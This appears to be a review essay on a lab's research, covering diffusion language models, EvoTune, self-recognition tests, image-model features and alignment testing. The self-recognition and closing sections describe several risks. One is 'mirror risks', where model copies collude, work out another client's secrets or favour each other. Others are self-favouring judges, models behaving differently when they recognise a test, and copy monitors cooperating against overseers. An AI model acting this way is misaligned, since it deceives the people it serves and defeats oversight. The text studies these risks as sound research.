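Perplexity may be a poor guide for comparing these models. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, including Deschenaux, trained all three kinds of model at 1.7 billion parameters. The uniform-state model had the worst perplexity but the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Less Uniform Discrete Diffusion is More Powerful and Scalable* (2026) is more cautious and argues that the usual training objective for uniform-state models itself hinders scaling.

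Most language models still write one token at a time (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*), but diffusion models are now much larger than those the lab tested. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a Google model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. It refines blocks of 256 tokens and writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one GPU. Google made it by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which suggests that developers need not train large diffusion models from scratch. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) instead proposes keeping the ordinary model and adding a small diffusion component that drafts several tokens at once without changing the quality of the output. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, Uno, is up to three times as fast as the model it builds on and beats DiffusionGemma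 on tests of coding, tool use and long-context reasoning. Diffusion may therefore be more useful as an addition to ordinary language models than as a replacement for them.

### EvoTune: training a model while it searches

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, apply the same kind of comparison to a search for better algorithms. Their method, EvoTune, builds on FunSearch, an earlier system in which a language model repeatedly improves on the best programs found so far. FunSearch never changes the language model itself. EvoTune trains it on the results of the search, in a repeating cycle:

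1. The system takes two high-scoring programs from a database and puts them, with their scores, in a prompt that asks for a better one.
2. The language model writes several answers, each with a line of reasoning and a new Python program.
3. A scorer runs every program on a fixed set of problems and measures how good its solutions are.
4. The system adds the working programs to the database, which it divides into separate groups so that different approaches can develop side by side.
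5. At regular intervals, DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, favouring the one with the better program. Answers whose programs failed serve as further examples of what to avoid.

Each round of training starts again from the original language model and uses good programs from the whole search. This helps keep the answers varied, because a search that keeps producing the same idea stops improving. For the same reason, the team reversed the direction of the KL penalty. The reversed penalty discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the reference model gives, whereas the usual one mainly discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give. In a test on one task, the search found better programs, and a larger number of distinct ones, with the reversed penalty. The team also tried replacing DPO with a version of ReST, Gulcehre's earlier method,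 but it did worse and was more sensitive to its settings.

In the first of three tasks, bin packing, the program assigns arriving items to as few bins as possible. In the second, the travelling salesman problem, it guides an existing search for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the third, Flatpack, it places blocks to cover as much of a grid as possible. The baseline was a FunSearch-style search with the same language model but no training. The table shows the average optimality gap, or how far solutions fall short of the best possible, for the top 50 programs on new problems after 22,400 attempts. The first number in each cell is the baseline, and each result is an average over ten runs.

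| Language model | Bin packing | Travelling salesman | Flatpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3.77 → 3.21 | 2.572 → 2.566 | 0.148 → 0.126 |
| Granite 3.1, 2B | 2.97 → 2.82 | 2.548 → 2.534 | 0.118 → 0.113 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini, 3.8B | 3.19 → 2.80 | 2.611 → 2.575 | 0.131 → 0.121 |

EvoTune does better in all nine cases. It reduces the gap by 5% to 15% on bin packing and by 4% to 15% on Flatpack, but by less than 2% on the travelling salesman problem. On all three tasks, Granite without reinforcement learning beats Llama with it, so a developer using Llama, the smaller model, might gain more by switching to Granite than by adding reinforcement learning.

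EvoTune and the baseline made the same number of attempts, but EvoTune used additional computation for training. The results at smaller budgets partly address this imbalance. In seven of the nine cases, EvoTune did better after 16,000 attempts than the baseline did after 22,400, so training was usually worth at least 6,400 extra attempts. Surina and colleagues do not report whether training used less computation than those attempts would have. They also found it harder to improve the best programs than the average one, which matters because someone looking for a new algorithm needs only the best.

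They leave open whether the advantage would hold for larger models and longer searches. Meanwhile, AI-driven discovery has moved well beyond such tasks, and by late 2026 much larger systems had settled several long-standing open problems in mathematics.

*SIKeD* (2024) also trains a language model partly on its own output, here to solve mathematics problems. Small models trained on a large model's solutions often use a single reasoning strategy, even for problems it does not suit. SIKeD mixes the large model's solutions with the small model's own over several rounds of training, so that the small model learns which strategies work for it. This improved results on several mathematics datasets.

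## Tests of trained models: self-recognition, internal features and generalisation

The experiments described so far change one part of a model's training and measure the effect. In other studies, lab members examine how a finished model behaves or what its internal activity represents. This works even with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. But it rarely reveals which part of training caused a behaviour, and researchers can easily mistake an effect of the test's wording or layout for a property of the model.

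### Why self-recognition could be a security concern

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with Robert West's group at EPFL, tested whether language models can pick out their own text. Many companies rely on the same few models, so opposing parties may well use the same one. The paper gives the example of two lawyers who are identical except for what their clients have told them. If one recognises the other as a copy, it could simulate the other's next moves or try to work out the other client's secrets from past exchanges. The copies might also favour each other without telling their clients. Davidson and colleagues call these dangers "mirror risks".

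Developers also use language models to grade answers, and a judge that recognises its own answers might overrate them. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference where the preference was harmful. The correlation alone does not show that recognition causes the preference, since a model might both prefer an answer and identify it as its own because the answer looks good.

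### The security-question test

Davidson and colleagues had language models write their own security questions, like those banks use to check a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions whose answers should help it tell its own text from another model's. Many had no correct answer, such as a request to choose any person, object or concept and describe three of its attributes. Others asked for a poem, or for the number of times the letter "e" occurs in a sentence.

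All ten models then answered a sample of the questions, with no hint of their purpose. The team removed answers that named a model or its developer, which left between 50 and 200 usable questions from each model. The team then showed each model questions with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick the one it had written. Each model made more than 45,000 of these choices. The test needs only a model's written output, so outsiders can run it on closed models.

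Chance accuracy is 50% with two answers but only 20% with five. To compare the results, the team assumed that a model gives each answer a random score and picks the highest. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's own answer scores X higher on average. With two answers, this gives

accuracy = Φ(X/√2)

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. A model with no ability to recognise itself has X = 0 and is right half the time. One that is right 60% of the time with two answers has an X of about 0.36, and should be right about 44% of the time with three. Many of the models fitted this pattern fairly well.

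### What the models chose instead

The table shows accuracy for answers limited to 100 words, where 50% is chance. "Plain" answers go straight to the task. The others begin with a preamble, such as a compliment to the user, or contain some form of refusal.

| Model | Plain | With preamble | With refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 67 | 80 | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62 | 82 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 | 65 | 67 |
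| Claude 3 Haiku | 52 | 57 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52 | 62 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 60 | 62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 | 49 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 37 | 42 |
| Command R+ | 37 | 36 | 39 |

The scores below 50% are the most informative, because a model that was guessing would be right about half the time. Command R+ must therefore have had some reason to prefer other models' answers. With no limit on length, GPT-3.5 chose its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, while Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. The models broadly agreed on whose answers to pick, and the order resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models chose the answer they rated best, whichever model wrote it.

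Two further checks support this. The overall pattern was the same when the team asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. When the answers came from different questions, which makes their quality harder to compare, many models' results moved closer to 50%. The team suggests that training on human preferences leads a model to treat "mine" and "best" as nearly the same. But they had no independent measure of answer quality, so both the pattern and its cause remain conjectures.

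Answer quality does not fully explain the results. Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal and then did the task anyway, and Llama 3 70B tended to express enthusiasm for the question. These habits made their answers easier to spot, but both models also beat chance on plain answers. Some models exceeded 90% on particular questions, though a question that worked for one model often failed for others. Davidson and colleagues think a series of well-chosen questions could identify a model reliably. The averages may therefore understate the risk from someone who deliberately looks for such questions.

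The order of the answers also affected which one a model chose, much as answer length affected some models in the QRPO experiments. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no order preference when given two answers, but favoured the last when given three or five. Longer answers strengthened the bias in the models the team examined most closely.

With two answers, the team showed both orders and averaged the results, but this does not fully correct for position bias, which can still hide a real ability to recognise one's own answer. Suppose a model's own answer has an average lead of 1 in the scoring scheme above. Without position bias, the model is right 76% of the time. If the first position adds 3 to an answer's score, the model is right nearly every time when its own answer comes first and about 8% of the time when it comes second. The average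 is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Later tests of self-recognition

Other work from the same period had different results. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training, according to the review of earlier results in *Style, Not Self* (2026). Davidson and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the short, structured summaries, the smaller number of models or the model versions used.

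Newer models did no better in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a given text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%. When asked to identify which of the ten models had written a text, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, almost exactly chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' explanations often linked good writing with these two families, which fits the 2024 finding about quality.

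*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that trained classifiers can match text to its source model with high accuracy, so the texts do contain clues to which model wrote them. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a text may still have noticed those clues. GPT-5 answered "no" in one case because it was uncertain, by its own account, and in another on the grounds that GPT-5 had not been released.

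St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, examined why earlier studies disagreed. They varied the task, the presentation of the text, and whether a model judged one text at a time or compared several. Judging by quality was again a major confounding factor, but some models had a practical ability to recognise their own text. Training a model on one version of the test could improve its results on others, and could also make it favour its own answers when acting as a judge. This effect of training is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that recognition can lead to favouritism.

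In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a signal that does not depend on asking a model about authorship. They measured five models' uncertainty about the next token while reading answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's uncertainty was lowest when reading its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed it only after post-training.

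Llama could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, G. and Lindsey asked it to think of a food, then inserted an opening about haggis. In five subject areas, the model gave a probability between 56% and 99% that the opening was not its own. When they replaced its stored data on the question with data from a prompt that asked about haggis directly, the probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare the text with a plan it formed while reading the question. Davidson and colleagues' test rules out this kind of comparison, because the model sees its earlier answer in a fresh conversation.

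A model may recognise a style of writing more than its own authorship. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave the same Llama model one-sentence news summaries and measured the probability it assigned to having written them. The probability was 85% to 88% for its own summaries and near zero for human text, but it was similarly high for summaries by the version of Llama without post-training. It fell to 5% when Llama itself wrote in the voice of a pirate, but was 89% when it wrote in the voice of a librarian, which is closer to its usual manner.

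The 2024 result therefore still describes fairly well how a model without special training often fails to pick out its own text among answers from other chatbots. It does not support the broader claim that models cannot recognise their own output.

### Features inside an image model

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied the internal activity of SDXL Turbo, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt in one to four steps. At each of 256 positions in the developing image, a block of the network computes an update, a list of 1,280 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder approximates each update as a sum of learned features:

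update ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅₁₂₀f₅₁₂₀

Each feature f is a fixed pattern of 1,280 numbers, and s is its strength at that position. Most strengths are zero. In the version the team tested most fully, at most 160 of the 5,120 features are active at once. The autoencoder learns the features without labels, as it is trained to reproduce the updates as closely as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at where it is active and what happens when they change it.

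The team trained autoencoders for four blocks, using activity from 1.5 million prompts. Features in one block mostly affected composition. For a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, these features included strings of lights, tents and the suit. A second block held local details such as buttons and collars, and a third held colour, lighting and texture. The fourth was harder to interpret, and changing its features had little visible effect.

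The researchers change a picture by adding a feature to the updates at chosen positions or subtracting it from them. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to a pirate's face gave it tiger markings. Turning down features in the sloth picture removed lights and tents from the background.

For a more systematic test, the team generated 296 pairs of pictures covering nine categories of edit. The pictures in each pair started from the same noise and had nearly identical prompts, such as one with a pig and one with a bunny. The team moved features from one picture's computation into the other's, then measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much of the original picture had changed. Autoencoder features gave a better balance between the two than individual neurons or copying the whole activity of the selected region in every category except deleting objects, where the object sometimes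 moved elsewhere. Copying the whole activity also worked very well, so the main advantage of the features is finer control.

The prompt and the starting noise stay the same in these experiments, so the change to the feature must have caused the change in the picture. But an added feature may be stronger than it would ever be in normal use. Removing an active feature gives better evidence of what the model normally does with it, although other features may carry some of the same information. A visible effect also does not prove that the researchers' label covers everything the feature does.

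Autoencoders trained on one-step generation also worked on four-step generation, and on the original SDXL model with 20 or more steps. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts from image generators. Erasing a concept is harder than making a single edit, because the concept must not return through the remaining features.

### New combinations of familiar objects

*Imagine the Unseen World* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can apply a rule to new combinations of familiar properties. The model sees a picture of two objects and must produce the next one, in which the objects have, for example, swapped shapes. It might see blue squares and green circles in training, then a blue circle in the test. Each of the benchmark's 12 tasks has 64,000 training examples and 8,000 test examples, and the easier versions show the model more of the possible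 combinations. Kim and colleagues compared four kinds of neural network with an "oracle" that receives the objects' true properties instead of extracting them from the picture. They described studies of this ability as "in their infancy", compared with considerable progress on similar problems in language. Unlike the two studies above, this one trains models on the benchmark's own examples, so a score reflects a model's design and training data and is little evidence of how a general-purpose image generator would perform.

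### From test results to alignment

The lab says it aims for trustworthy systems. Tests of trained models can check parts of that aim, such as whether a model acting as a judge favours its own answers. Robust alignment is harder to test because it requires a model to behave as intended in situations the researchers did not try.

A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people on 13 abilities. The median model beat the human groups only at judging whether a text came from an evaluation, real use or some other stage of a model's life cycle. Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Safety tests that insert the start of an answer have a similar weakness. G. and Lindsey warn that a model may not continue such text as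 it would continue its own.

Developers can also check models while they are in use, and members of the lab have studied how much it costs to have one model monitor another and how reliable this is. If the two models are copies, the mirror risks that Davidson and colleagues describe could apply to the monitor. Their test gave the models nothing to gain from recognising a copy, so it cannot show whether copies would cooperate against the people relying on them.
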